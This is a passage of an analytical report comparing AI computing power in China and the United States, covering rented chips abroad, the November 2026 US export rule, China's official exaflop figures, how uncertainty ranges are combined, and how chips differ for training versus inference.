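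Distance matters little when a Chinese company rents chips at a single site abroad. During training, chips constantly exchange results, but they do so inside the data centre. The link to China carries instructions, training data and copies of the model, none of which has to arrive within a fraction of a second. Johor is roughly 3,800 kilometres from Shanghai, and light in a fibre-optic cable makes the round trip in about 40 milliseconds. Real connections are slower, but the delay is still short compared with the seconds a model often takes to write a reply.

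Alibaba and ByteDance seem to have trained their most advanced models mainly on Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia, according to Tan.

Distance matters more if a company spreads one training run over several sites, because the chips have to exchange results over long-distance links. ChinaTalk's figure of a million H100e covers chips in many data centres on several continents, so a Chinese developer couldn't use them as one cluster. INF Tech's 2,300 chips are enough to adapt an advanced model but far too few to train one from scratch.

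### The November 2026 rule

BIS changed the rules for rented chips with Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), an interim rule that took effect on 19 November. Its main terms are:

- Exporters need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre if they know that it will provide a "significant" volume of computing power to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. BIS reviews each application individually.
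- A data centre that starts serving such customers later also needs a licence, even if it bought its chips before then.
- Data centres that already served them have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. Those that continue without one face future export restrictions.
- Commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose posts on social media or products in online shops, are exempt.
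- Shipments of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil need a licence whoever the customer is, unless the recipient or its ultimate parent has headquarters in the United States and the exporter reports the shipment.

"Significant" means more than 12 million TPP in total, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). That limit equals about 760 H100s, or 200 B300s, which would fill fewer than three racks. INF Tech's Blackwell chips total more than seven times the limit.

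An operator can't avoid the limit by dividing a customer's work among connected buildings, because the rule counts "linked data centers" together. These are sites that share resources and balance work over a network.

### What licences could reveal

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced the rule without saying how much computing power it affects (EconoTimes, *U.S. Rule Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing Abroad*, 2026). The February deadline could give officials their first list of large rentals. If applicants have to list their remote users, as BIS rules already require for the H200, officials could replace ChinaTalk's ranges for individual sites with actual numbers. They could also compare the list with deals reported in the press, which would give the first real evidence for the size of the multiplier.

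The list would still have gaps. Any chips that ByteDance, TikTok's owner, uses only to recommend videos could be exempt. Rentals below the threshold don't need a licence. Operators that drop their Chinese customers before February may never apply for one, so their past rentals would go unrecorded. Data centres in the United States would probably be missing too, because domestic chip sales to American companies aren't exports. The Remote Access Security Act, which the House of Representatives has passed, would give BIS clear authority over cloud access, including access to chips in the United States.

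Licence applications are confidential, so outsiders may learn more from the comments that companies send to BIS before 19 January 2027.

The rule is also changing how much computing power Chinese companies rent abroad. In the week before BIS announced it, Chinese AI companies were trying to rent more Nvidia capacity abroad because they feared new restrictions, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI firms rush to secure Nvidia chip capacity* (2026). EconoTimes' *Nvidia asks partners to hold server shipments to Southeast Asia* (2026) reports that Nvidia has since told manufacturers to suspend server shipments to four Southeast Asian countries. Yicai Global's *SE Asian Data Center Boom to Likely Cool* (2026) describes the suspension as temporary. While it lasts, Chinese companies may hold contracts for chips that no one can deliver, and a count of signed deals will overstate their computing power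 by more than it did in the spring.

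## Checking China's total against workloads and official figures

ChinaTalk's total of 2.8 million H100e comes from counting chips, and more than a third of it is rented capacity abroad that outsiders can barely observe. Two ways to check the total are to estimate how many chips China's AI work requires and to convert the figures that Chinese government bodies publish.

### Working back from workloads

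A second writer at ChinaTalk estimated China's computing power from its workloads, without seeing the result of the chip count. The calculation has five steps:

1. Chatbots, business software, recommendation systems, video generation, surveillance and other inference would keep about 237,000 H100e running continuously.
2. Chips that serve users process requests only part of the time. ChinaTalk assumes 55%, so this work needs about 431,000 H100e.
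3. Training takes about 298 million H100e-hours a year. ChinaTalk assumes that training clusters run for four months a year at 80% utilisation, or 2,336 hours, so training needs another 128,000 H100e.
4. Together, inference and training need at least 558,000 H100e.
5. ChinaTalk assumes that only 20% of all the chips China has bought are active at any moment. Dividing 558,000 by 20% gives 2.8 million.

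Several of the inputs are rough guesses. ChinaTalk attributes 50,000 H100e to business customers by assuming that Chinese demand is 40% of American demand, and it had to estimate American demand too. It is least confident in its estimate of 45,000 H100e for surveillance, military and industrial systems. For training, it starts with the 2.788 million chip-hours that the Chinese company DeepSeek reported for its V3 model and adds 50% for suspected under-reporting. The annual training total equals about 71 runs of that size.

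The estimate depends more on the 20% than on any of these. ChinaTalk's range is 10% to 30%, which gives 5.6 million H100e at 10% and 1.9 million at 30%.

### Idle chips counted twice

The calculation counts some idle time twice. The 55% in step 2 allows for quiet nights, spare capacity for busy periods and pauses between requests. But ChinaTalk defines the 20% in step 5 as the share of all purchased chips "doing anything at a given moment", which already excludes chips that are idle overnight. The calculation also counts idle training chips twice, because step 3 allows for eight idle months a year and ChinaTalk lists gaps between training runs as a reason for the 20%.

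The calculation should start with the average number of busy chips, so that the 20% is used only once. Inference keeps 237,000 H100e busy. Spreading 298 million hours of training over the 8,760 hours in a year adds 34,000, for a total of 271,000.

| Share of all chips that are busy | ChinaTalk's method | Dividing once |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5.6 million H100e | 2.7 million H100e |
| 20% | 2.8 million H100e | 1.4 million H100e |
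| 30% | 1.9 million H100e | 0.9 million H100e |

ChinaTalk's result is also inconsistent with its own assumption. If China has 2.8 million H100e and 271,000 are busy, the busy share is just under 10%, half of what ChinaTalk assumed.

Dividing twice would be correct if the 20% were the share of purchased chips installed and in service. But then four out of five chips would be in transit, in storage or in reserve, which is hard to believe when Chinese companies are competing for chips. Worldwide, about 80% of the chips sold by the end of 2025 would have been running by then if chips started operating three months after sale. Using 80% for China would give a total of only 700,000 H100e.

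### Whether the two estimates confirm each other

The match between ChinaTalk's two totals is weak evidence that either is right. The chip count includes about 1 million H100e that Chinese companies rent abroad, leaving about 1.8 million inside China. The workload estimate should be compared with the 1.8 million, because the 20% figure describes chips that China has bought. However, some of the workloads may run on rented chips, which would make the workload estimate too high for that comparison.

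Dividing once gives 1.4 million, reasonably close to 1.8 million. But uncertainty in the utilisation rate alone gives a range of 0.9 million to 2.7 million, so the method would have been consistent with many different chip counts. ChinaTalk acknowledges that both of its estimates could be wrong in ways that cancel out.

Official figures for token use suggest that the workload estimate is too low. A token is a short piece of text, such as a word or part of one. Liu Liehong, head of the National Data Administration, said China's daily use reached 100 trillion tokens at the end of 2025 and 140 trillion by March 2026 (Fujian Government, 2026). In its estimate for business customers, ChinaTalk assumes that one H100e processes 0.8 million tokens an hour. At that rate, 140 trillion tokens a day would keep 7.3 million H100e running continuously, more than twice ChinaTalk's total for China.

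For 237,000 H100e to do the work, each would have to process about 25 million tokens an hour. The gap may be smaller than it looks if the official count includes text that models read, which chips process much faster than they generate replies. Small models also need less computing power per token.

Token use is a poor guide to the number of chips, because it rose almost 100-fold during 2025 and China's stock of chips didn't grow nearly as fast. ChinaTalk's projections have the same weakness. If inference demand grew fivefold in 2026, ChinaTalk's method would imply about 11 million H100e by year-end, over four times the official total for September.

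### China's official totals

The Chinese government publishes a national figure for "intelligent computing power", its term for AI compute, in exaflops. One exaflop is 1,000 petaflops, or a billion billion operations per second. The United States publishes no equivalent, so this check works only for China.

In a speech in March 2026, Liu gave the figure of 1,590 exaflops for the end of 2025. *Liu Liehong talks up China's AI surge* (Trivium China, 2026) dates his appearance at the China Development Forum to 23 March. According to *报告指出:我国智能算力规模位居全球第二* (高, 2026), the National Data Administration's annual report in June specified that the figure is for 16-bit arithmetic.

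At a press conference on 21 April, Zhang Yunming, a vice-minister at the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT), gave the figure of 1,882 exaflops for the end of March, according to Xinhua Daily Telegraph's *China’s Intelligent Computing Power Capacity Reaches 1,882 EFLOPS* (2026). CGTN (2026), a state broadcaster, confirmed that this figure is also for 16-bit arithmetic.

The table converts each official total at the H100's 16-bit rate (989 teraflops) and at its 8-bit rate, which is twice as high.

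| Total at the end of | Exaflops | H100e if 16-bit | H100e if 8-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | 788 | 0.80 million | 0.40 million |
| December 2025 | 1,590 | 1.61 million | 0.80 million |
| March 2026 | 1,882 | 1.90 million | 0.95 million |
| June 2026 | 2,185 | 2.21 million | 1.10 million |
| September 2026 | 2,592 | 2.62 million | 1.31 million |

The 16-bit column is correct for December and March, and probably for the other dates too. TechNode's *China targets 9,800 EFLOPS of intelligent computing capacity by 2030* (2026) reports that the June 2026 total was up 177% in a year, which matches the 788 exaflops that Huanqiu's *2025中国算力大会* (2025) gave for June 2025. The 2030 target of 9,800 exaflops would be about 9.9 million H100e at 16 bits.

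China's official total for the end of 2025 is therefore about 1.6 million H100e. That is close to ChinaTalk's 1.8 million for chips inside China and to the 1.9 million reached by adding smuggled chips and chips from smaller Chinese makers to Epoch's ownership count. The official total supports those estimates better than the workload calculation does, because the government can collect data from data centre operators.

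The official figures also help in assessing the gap between Epoch's ownership and customs counts. Epoch's 10% share for China implies about 3 million H100e by mid-2026, while the official total was 2.2 million. The official total rose by 600,000 H100e in the six months to mid-2026, an increase that Huawei's forecast output and modest supplies from other sources could explain. Either the customs method overcounts China's chips, or the official total leaves some out.

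### What the official totals may include

MIIT's *Action Plan for the High-Quality Development of Computing Power Infrastructure* (2023) divides computing power into general computing, intelligent computing and supercomputing. It lists GPUs and other specialised chips under intelligent computing but sets no minimum speed. Graphics cards and old accelerators could therefore count as intelligent computing, although ChinaTalk and Epoch leave most of them out.

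Shipment records can also bring old machines into a total. A 2022 index of Chinese computing power, translated by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, included a separate count based on about six years of server shipments. Some of the servers in such a count would no longer be running. It is unclear whether the current totals use the same method.

The 2025 annual report describes China's data-centre racks as "in use" but doesn't use that phrase for the 1,590 exaflops, so the total could include chips that were installed but not yet working. Nothing in the official statements indicates that it includes data centres that were only planned.

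The government can observe only part of the total directly. At the end of December 2025 it could monitor 857 exaflops (高, 2025, *我国建成高质量数据集超10万个,规模超890PB*), or 54% of the year-end total. By spring 2026 its platform had connected 1,370 exaflops, or almost three-quarters of the March total. Those 1,370 exaflops equal about 1.4 million H100e if operators reported their chips' dense ratings, or about 0.7 million if they reported sparse ratings.

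The coverage may also have changed over time. *我国智能算力规模达2592EFLOPS* (周 and 赵, 2026) reports 146% growth in the year to September 2026, which implies a total of about 1,054 exaflops in September 2025. The total would then have risen by 536 exaflops in the last three months of 2025. That equals about 540,000 H100e, slightly more than Epoch's estimate of 530,000 for Huawei's output in the whole year. Some of that increase was probably existing equipment that officials had not previously counted. The year-end figure also came from a different agency.

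Older official figures use a different scale. MIIT put China's AI compute at 90 exaflops at the end of 2024, according to the Fujian Government (2025). At 16 bits, that would be 91,000 H100e, less than the compute of the H800s alone that China had legally bought by then. IDC and the server maker Inspur estimated 725 exaflops for 2024, according to the reporter 谷. The older official figures probably use 32-bit arithmetic, as the government's 2025 target does, according to *More Than Meets the AI* (Hanso, 2025). Comparing the 90 exaflops with the 788 for June 2025 would misleadingly suggest that China's AI compute grew almost ninefold in six months.

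### The claim of 6,000 times more compute

*China’s dark compute power could be 6,000 times higher than current estimates* (The Star, 2026), republished from the South China Morning Post, compared the 1,882 exaflops with China's machines on the Top500, a ranking of the world's fastest supercomputers. The ratio of 6,000 implies that those machines had a combined speed of about 0.3 exaflops.

The two numbers measure different things. The Top500 records how fast individual supercomputers run a test in 64-bit arithmetic, and it includes only machines whose owners submit results. Chinese institutions had stopped submitting their most advanced machines. The official total adds up the theoretical 16-bit speeds of AI chips throughout the country.

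Differences in precision alone can greatly change a computer's measured speed. El Capitan, an American supercomputer, is 9.2 times as fast on a test that allows lower precision as on the standard Top500 test, according to Tom's Hardware. The article in The Star acknowledges that the figures aren't directly comparable and estimates that China's total would fall to between 120 and 230 exaflops by the Top500's standard. That is still 400 to 700 times the ranked machines' total, but this ratio compares a whole country's AI chips with a short list of supercomputers.

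A new Chinese supercomputer, LineShine, took first place in the June 2026 ranking with about 2.2 exaflops. Adding it to the earlier machines would cut the ratio from 6,000 to about 750, although LineShine uses ordinary processors rather than AI accelerators.

The official figure of 1.9 million H100e was close to ChinaTalk's earlier estimate for chips inside China, so it gave no evidence of a hidden supply.

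### Idle data centres and companies short of chips

Many Chinese data centres have more computing power than they can use. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a state research institute, found that AI data centres supplied about 3.8 billion card-hours in 2025 and customers used 1.4 billion, or 36.8%. *全国500座智算中心* (赛格大道, 2026), a September article, cites this figure and an estimate of about 30% from Inspur's research institute.

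The CAICT figure probably covers only part of the country's chips. A card available all year supplies 8,760 card-hours, so 3.8 billion card-hours is equivalent to about 434,000 cards. Chinese companies shipped 1.65 million AI chips in 2025 alone, by IDC's count.

*China's intelligent computing capacity reaches 2,185 EFLOPS* (闫, 2026) reports that MIIT gave a much higher utilisation rate, 71.4%, in July 2026. That rate covers all computing facilities, not just those for AI. It may also measure the share of racks that contain equipment, even if the servers in them are idle. MIIT told officials to monitor that share in its 2023 plan.

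Local governments are one cause of the idle capacity. 赛格大道 reports that officials judge projects by investment, number of racks and petaflops, while AI companies care about how much each chip costs and how heavily it is used. CAICT's *人工智能算力基础设施赋能研究报告* (November 2025) found that usage varied widely between centres, especially those built by local governments or state-backed companies. *Backlash vs boom* (Chen, 2026) reported that towns and counties were still competing for new data centres in July 2026, despite concerns about overbuilding.

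At the same time, the leading AI companies don't have enough chips. Alibaba's chief executive, Wu Yongming, told investors in 2026 that almost no card in the company's cloud servers was idle. 赛格大道 puts demand for Chinese AI chips at more than 4.2 million a year and SMIC's capacity at about 2.6 million, a shortfall of almost 40%.

In July, *China faces AI compute divide as advanced capacity falls short* (Liang, 2026) explained why the idle chips don't solve the shortage. Many are less powerful, run software that doesn't suit the customers' models, or sit in centres that lack a good way to find customers and schedule their work. A national total still counts these chips in full.

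Some reports of vacancy refer to empty data-centre space rather than unused chips. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) found high vacancy in Chinese data centres in September alongside a shortage of AI capacity. An empty hall lowers the occupancy rate but contains no chips, so it doesn't affect an H100e total.

The reported rates for AI centres are at or above the top of ChinaTalk's 10% to 30% range. Dividing ChinaTalk's workload estimate once by Inspur's 30% gives a requirement of 900,000 H100e, about half of the chips ChinaTalk counts inside China. The workload estimate therefore probably leaves out a lot of AI work, unless chips outside the surveyed centres are idle much more often.

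## Adding the channels and stating the uncertainty

At the end of 2025 the United States hosted about eight times as much AI computing power as China. American companies owned at least 15 times as much as Chinese companies had bought through official channels, but could use only five to seven times as much as Chinese companies could. The table lists these counts in H100e.

| Count at the end of 2025 | United States | China | Ratio |
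|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted | 13.8 million (12.4–15.2 million) | 1.8 million (1.4–2.5 million) | 8 |
| Owned, official purchases only | 15.6–18.3 million | 1.05 million (0.9–1.2 million) | 15–17 |
| Owned, with smuggled chips and smaller Chinese makers | 15.6–18.3 million | 1.9 million (1.5–2.9 million) | 8–10 |
| Accessible | 14.6–18.4 million | 2.8 million (2.3–3.9 million) | 5–7 |

The American ranges are rough limits rather than 90% intervals. The range for hosted compute allows for a 10% error in the world total. For owned compute, the low end covers seven large companies, and the high end adds every chip with an unlisted owner except those probably smuggled to China. For accessible compute, the low end leaves out everything Chinese companies may be renting, and the high end includes every chip outside China.

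The Chinese figures for hosted and accessible compute come from ChinaTalk, and those for owned compute start from Epoch's count. The ranges for these figures combine the intervals for each channel, on the assumption that errors in different channels are independent.

Three published figures for China's share of the world total correspond to different rows. Epoch's 5% covers official purchases, and its 10% covers chips by location, though it runs to the middle of 2026. ChinaTalk describes its accessible total as "about an eighth" of the world's computing power, but 2.8 million out of 20 million is 14%, or about a seventh. The ratio of the American share to the Chinese share is 15 to 1 for ownership (78% and 5%) and 7 to 1 for location (72% and 10%).

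OpenAI was using about 1.7 million H100e in December 2025, nearly the combined computing power of all the chips in China, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). The median estimates for the five largest American developers add up to 6.1 million, only about twice China's accessible total. But the Chinese total covers chips used for any purpose, including surveillance and shopping recommendations, while the American total leaves out most such work.

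### What has changed in 2026

Only the hosted count has data for both countries in 2026. By the middle of that year the United States had about 21.6 million H100e. China had 3 million by Epoch's customs method or 2.2 million by the Chinese government's figures, so the United States had between 7 and 10 times as much. The official Chinese total reached 2.6 million in September.

Epoch's ownership estimates stop at the end of 2025, and ChinaTalk hasn't repeated its count of rented chips. Dividing ChinaTalk's 2.8 million by a more recent world total would make China's share appear to have collapsed.

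### Combining the ranges

ChinaTalk gives a 90% interval of 1.8 million to 4.8 million H100e for its total. It seems to have added up the low ends of its channels and then the high ends. It also appears to have built its smuggling range this way, from separate ranges for 2024 and 2025, so the calculation has five parts:

| Part | Low end | Median | High end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 395,000 | 463,000 | 570,000 |
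| Smuggled in 2024 | 17,500 | 140,000 | 780,000 |
| Smuggled in 2025 | 176,000 | 312,000 | 565,000 |
| Made in China | 560,000 | 904,000 | 1,100,000 |
| Rented abroad | 600,000 | 1,026,000 | 1,800,000 |
| Sum | 1,749,000 | 2,845,000 | 4,815,000 |

Adding the five low ends together and the five high ends together makes the total range too wide unless all the errors go in the same direction. Each part has a 5% chance of being below its low end. If the errors are independent, the chance that all five are below at once is 1 in 3.2 million.

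A Monte Carlo simulation combines the parts properly:

1. Give each part a distribution that fits its median and interval.
2. Draw one random value from each distribution.
3. Add the five values to get one possible total.
4. Repeat many times. ChinaTalk used 200,000 draws for its smuggling estimate.
5. Sort the totals. The middle one is the median, and the 90% interval runs from the value that 5% of the totals fall below to the value that 5% exceed.

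The median of the total usually isn't the sum of the medians. Suppose two independent channels each have a 60% chance of containing 100,000 H100e and a 40% chance of containing 200,000. Each channel's median is 100,000, so the medians add up to 200,000. But there is only a 36% chance that both channels contain 100,000. There is a 48% chance that exactly one contains 200,000, for a total of 300,000, and a 16% chance that both do, for a total of 400,000. The median of the total is therefore 300,000.

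The effect is smaller in real estimates but still visible. Epoch AI published smuggling estimates for 2024 and 2025 as well as for the two years together:

| | 2024 | 2025 | Sum of the two years | Epoch's two-year estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low end | 64,000 | 189,000 | 253,000 | 294,000 |
| Median | 159,000 | 480,000 | 639,000 | 663,000 |
| High end | 419,000 | 1,289,000 | 1,708,000 | 1,593,000 |

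Epoch's median is higher than the sum of the medians, and its interval is narrower than the one from adding the ends.

A reader without a simulation can approximate the total's interval by squaring the distance from each part's median to its low end, adding the squares, and taking the square root. The result is the distance from the total's median to its low end, and the same steps work for the high end. For ChinaTalk's five parts, the low end is about 580,000 H100e below the median and the high end about 1,060,000 above it, so the interval is 2.3 million to 3.9 million. This shortcut is exact only for independent, bell-shaped errors. A full simulation would probably also raise the median slightly, to about 2.9 million.

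### When errors are linked

Errors are linked when one assumption affects several channels. ChinaTalk's figures for smuggled and rented chips both depend on the B200's performance rating. Epoch uses 2.53 H100e per chip, but the lower-power version is worth about 2.27. If most of the B200s were the lower-power version, China's rented total could fall by as much as 100,000 H100e, and the smuggled total would fall too. The simulation should draw the rating once and use it for both channels, because separate draws would let a high value in one cancel a low value in the other, which can't happen.

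Epoch's smuggling model splits 2025 into the months before, during and after the US restrictions on the H20. Independent draws for the three periods would make the year's total look too certain, so Epoch multiplies all three estimates by the same random factor. In 90% of draws, that factor is between about 0.4 and 2.3.

The errors in the smuggling estimates for 2024 and 2025 also seem to be linked. If they were independent, the shortcut would give a two-year interval of roughly 330,000 to 1.5 million H100e. Epoch's interval is wider, at 294,000 to 1.6 million, probably because an error in the detection rate would affect both years.

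Some links between channels make the total more certain. If Megaspeed's missing chips turn out to be rented to Chinese customers in Malaysia, they move from the smuggled channel to the rented one, and China's accessible total stays the same. A simulation that treats the channels as unrelated would sometimes count these chips twice and sometimes miss them.

Correlation measures how closely two errors move together, from 0 for no link to 1 for a perfect one. The effect on ChinaTalk's total is large:

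| Correlation between every pair of parts | 90% interval for China's accessible compute |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2.3–3.9 million H100e |
| 0.5 | 2.0–4.4 million H100e |
| 1 | 1.7–4.8 million H100e |

ChinaTalk's published interval is therefore close to the result for perfectly linked errors. The errors are less closely linked than that, which makes the interval too wide, but ChinaTalk's range for rented chips is probably too narrow. These two problems may roughly offset each other, leaving the published interval about right.

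### Studies that share data

Links between studies are easier to miss. ChinaTalk took 1.16 million of its 2.8 million H100e from Epoch's figures for legal imports and Huawei chips. Another 140,000 come from the smuggling estimate by Grunewald and Fist at CNAS (2025), who called it a "high-level distribution of possible outcomes" rather than a sum of confirmed cases.

The total of 1.16 million is close to the 1.05 million that Epoch attributes to Chinese owners, but this doesn't confirm either number, because both come from Epoch's data. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Chip Owners* (2026) builds its ownership estimates on Epoch's chip sales database. If that database contained 100,000 too many Huawei 910Cs, both totals would be about 77,000 H100e too high.

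Averaging the two totals wouldn't remove the error either, because averaging helps when studies make different mistakes, and these two would make the same one. The support for a number depends on how many separate sources of evidence are behind it, not on how many studies quote it.

China's official figure is a better check because it comes at least partly from data centre operators, who don't rely on Epoch's chip counts. It is equivalent to 1.6 million H100e at the end of 2025, which is within the 1.4 million to 2.5 million range for chips in China. Customs records also provide separate evidence, although Epoch has to convert their dollar values into chips.

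### Errors that leave the ratio alone

Some errors, such as ignoring the delay between a chip's sale and its first use, change both countries' totals by similar proportions, much as a different reference chip would. They therefore have little effect on the ratio.

About 16 million of the world's 20 million H100e were running at the end of 2025 if chips start running three months after they are sold, and only 12 million if they take six months, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). CoreWeave reported in May 2025 that installation took about three months, and it had cut that to weeks by the end of the year. However, Nvidia may record a sale before the cloud company receives the chips, which would make the full delay longer than the installation time.

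With a three-month delay, the American hosted total falls by about a fifth, to 11 million H100e. China's total falls by a smaller share because its stock was growing more slowly. China added roughly 280,000 H100e in the last quarter of 2025, so about 1.5 million of its 1.8 million would have been running. The ratio of the American total to the Chinese total falls only from 7.6 to 7.2, although the world total drops by 4 million H100e.

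Other errors mainly affect one country. A wrong rating for Huawei's Ascend chips changes only the Chinese total. So does a wrong price for the H20, which Nvidia sold almost entirely to China. Counting Blackwell chips at their 4-bit speed raises the American total much more than the Chinese one.

Mistakes about who is renting a chip change the ratio most, because they change both countries' totals. If Chinese companies were renting 400,000 H100e more from American clouds than ChinaTalk estimates, China's accessible total would rise to 3.2 million, and the low estimate for the United States would fall from 14.6 million to 14.2 million. The ratio would drop from 5.2 to 4.4.

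### Which inputs matter most for China

The next table changes one input to ChinaTalk's calculation at a time and keeps the others fixed. For smuggling, it replaces ChinaTalk's figure with the results of Epoch's diversion method.

| Input | Values tried | China's accessible total | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of smuggling detected | 80% to 10% | 2.6–3.9 million H100e | 1.3 million |
| Computing power rented abroad | 600,000 to 1.8 million H100e | 2.4–3.6 million | 1.2 million |
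| Huawei's output in 2025 | 200,000 to 1 million chips | 2.5–3.0 million | 0.5 million |
| Performance of Ascend chips | lowest to highest plausible ratings | 2.6–2.9 million | 0.35 million |
| Price of the H20 | 20% above to 20% below Epoch's | 2.8–2.9 million | 0.1 million |

The first two are nearly tied, and their order could easily be reversed. Epoch averages its diversion method with a count of dealers in China, which reduces the effect of the detection rate. There is no second method for checking the estimate of rented computing power.

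The ranking of inputs also depends on the definition. Rented chips don't affect a count of hosted compute. Epoch's 5% leaves out both smuggled and rented chips, the top two inputs, so Huawei's output becomes its largest source of error. A better estimate of smuggling would greatly improve ChinaTalk's number but wouldn't change Epoch's.

### Checking a published figure

Five questions catch most of the mistakes in published comparisons:

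- Date: do the national figure and the world total describe the same moment? ChinaTalk's 2.8 million H100e is 14% of the 20 million sold by the end of 2025. It would be almost 19% of the 15 million that Epoch AI first published in January 2026, and 9% of the stock in the middle of that year.
- Definition: does the figure cover chips in the country, chips its companies own, or chips they can use?
- Unit: is it a number of chips or an amount of computing power, and at what precision? China has 18% of the world's AI chips but 10% of its computing power, by Epoch's customs count.
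- Channels: does it include smuggled chips, rented chips and those from smaller Chinese makers?
- Interval: is there one, and did the estimator simulate it or just add up the ends?

The most widely repeated comparison gives the United States 75% of the world's AI computing power and China 15%. It comes from Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025), in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, who collected public information on about 500 large systems. A year later the Japanese bank MUFG used the same percentages in MUFG's *The AI Weekly* (2026), with several changes:

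| Question | Pilz and colleagues | MUFG |
|---|---|---|
| Date | March 2025 | "currently", with a note about 2025–26 estimates |
| Definition | systems located in each country | compute that the United States "controls" |
| Unit | 16-bit operations per second | not stated |
| Channels | known systems, with 10–20% of world capacity | "global frontier AI compute" |
| Interval | none for the shares | none |

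MUFG lists both Epoch and the Federal Reserve as sources, but the Federal Reserve used data that ended in July 2025 and treated the Chinese figures as lower bounds.

Other sources also word the claim differently. In a summary quoted by HumanProgress, a website that publishes data on living standards, the researchers described the United States as "owning" about 75%, although their figure measures where the computing power is located. The Institute for Progress correctly wrote that the computing power was "deployed" in the United States, but applied the share to the whole world. In October 2026 何 reported that Epoch had estimated the American share at about 75% for the end of 2025, which is nine months after the date in the original study.

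Even within the original study, the ratio between the two countries depends on the unit. Pilz and colleagues give totals of 850,000 H100e for the United States and 110,000 for China, a ratio of almost 8 to 1, but the 16-bit totals behind the percentages give a ratio of about 5 to 1. To calculate H100e, the researchers took each system's rating at the lowest precision its chips support and divided it by the H100's 8-bit rating. A system with only a 16-bit rating on record therefore counts for half as much as it would in a 16-bit comparison. The researchers often didn't know which chips Chinese systems used, which may be why China's total falls so much further when measured in H100e.

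If the percentages describe where the world's chips are located, 75% for the United States is slightly high and 15% for China is much too high. Epoch's customs estimate gives shares of 72% and 10% for 2022 to mid-2026. ChinaTalk's figure for China is 14%, close to the 15%, but it includes about a million H100e in data centres outside China, which the original study counted in the countries where they are located.

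## Separating training capacity from inference capacity

An H100e total rates chips by arithmetic speed, which matters more for training than for generating text. The 1.5 million H20s that Chinese companies legally bought match about 1.8 million H100s in memory bandwidth but only 224,000 in arithmetic speed.

### Reading a prompt and writing an answer

A language model consists of billions of numbers, called weights, which are stored in the memory of the chip that runs the model. To process a token, the chip has to move the weights to its processor and calculate with them. Moving the weights takes the same time whether the chip then uses them for one token or for thousands.

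Inference has two stages. In prefill, the chip processes all the tokens in the user's prompt together. In decode, it generates the answer one token at a time and reads the model's weights from memory again for each token. Arithmetic speed therefore limits prefill and memory bandwidth limits decode, as Schreiber explains on the website of Aleph Alpha, a German AI company. Prefill determines how long users wait for an answer to start, and decode determines how fast the rest appears.

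Training resembles prefill because the chips process long stretches of text at once. It also depends on the network between the chips.

*Memory-Bound Inference*, a set of technical notes, gives the example of a model with 7 billion weights serving a single user. At 16-bit precision, the weights take up 14 gigabytes. An H100 can move 3.35 terabytes a second, so reading the weights for each token takes at least 4.2 milliseconds. The arithmetic for that token would take only 0.014 milliseconds at the chip's peak rate, so the processor is idle more than 99% of the time.

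The H20 has less than a sixth of the H100's arithmetic speed, but its memory is faster, at 4 terabytes a second. The same model would need at least these times on each chip:

| Task | H100 | H20 |
|---|---|---|
| Read a prompt of 2,048 tokens | 29 milliseconds | 194 milliseconds |
| Write one token of the answer | 4.2 milliseconds | 3.5 milliseconds |

### Counting the H20s by bandwidth

The bandwidth calculation works like the H100e formula, with memory speed in place of arithmetic speed:

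1,495,352 H20s × (4 ÷ 3.35) = 1.79 million H100s

The choice of measure makes much less difference for most other chips:

| Chip | Memory bandwidth (terabytes per second) | H100s by bandwidth | H100s by arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | 4.0 | 1.19 | 0.15 |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | 3.2 | 0.96 | 0.76–0.81 |
| Huawei Ascend 950PR | 1.6 | 0.48 | 0.51 |
| Huawei Ascend 950DT | 4.0 | 1.19 | 0.51 |
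| Nvidia B300 | 8.0 | 2.39 | 2.3–2.5 |

The figure of 1.8 million probably overstates what the H20s can do, because companies rarely use a whole chip to answer one person. They group requests into batches, and the chip moves the weights once for the whole batch. Each extra user adds arithmetic, which the H20 does slowly. In the example above, the H20 generates text faster than the H100 only while each chip serves fewer than about 44 users. With 300 or more, the H100 would be almost seven times as fast.

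Long conversations favour the H20. The chip keeps a record of each conversation, called the KV cache, and must read it to generate each new token. Users share the model's weights but not these records, so bandwidth remains important even in large batches. The H20 fleet's value for inference therefore likely lies between the two totals, depending on how many people each chip serves and how much text they send.

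A bandwidth total also needs more detailed sales data. Confusing the H100 with the H200 doesn't affect an H100e total, but it does affect a bandwidth total, because the H200's memory is over 40% faster. Epoch AI multiplies each quarter's shipments by each chip's bandwidth. Because Nvidia reports H100 and H200 sales together, Epoch has to estimate how quickly buyers switched from one to the other, using a curve based on six public data points.

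### Huawei and Nvidia under both measures

Huawei's output also compares better with Nvidia's when measured by bandwidth, though it remains far behind. In the bandwidth column, the 2026 figure for all memory sources comes from applying the ratings above to Epoch AI's forecast of 1.5 million Ascend chips. The other figures come directly from Epoch.

| Huawei's output as a share of Nvidia's | By arithmetic | By bandwidth |
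|---|---|---|
| 2026, Chinese HBM only | 0.5% | 1.4% |
| 2026, all sources of memory | just under 4% | about 5.6% |
| 2028, Chinese HBM only | about 1% | 3.2% |

The 950PR makes up half of the forecast and has less than half the memory bandwidth of an H100, which keeps the 2026 figure down. Huawei saves its scarce HBM for the 950DT, which is better at decode.

Epoch assumes that Huawei's 950DT costs about $20,000 and Nvidia's B300 about $40,000. At those prices, the B300 provides 3.4 times as much 4-bit arithmetic per dollar but the same memory bandwidth per dollar. This matters to a Chinese company with a limited budget, although Huawei's chips are in short supply.

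Grunewald, who co-wrote the CNAS smuggling estimate, also separated the two uses in a forecast for China in 2026, with 320,000 B300-equivalents for training and 670,000 for inference. Both figures measure the same supply, so adding them would count it twice. At 2.53 H100e per B300, the training figure converts to about 810,000 H100e. That ratio compares only arithmetic performance, so it can't be used to convert the inference figure.

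### The Inference Performance Index

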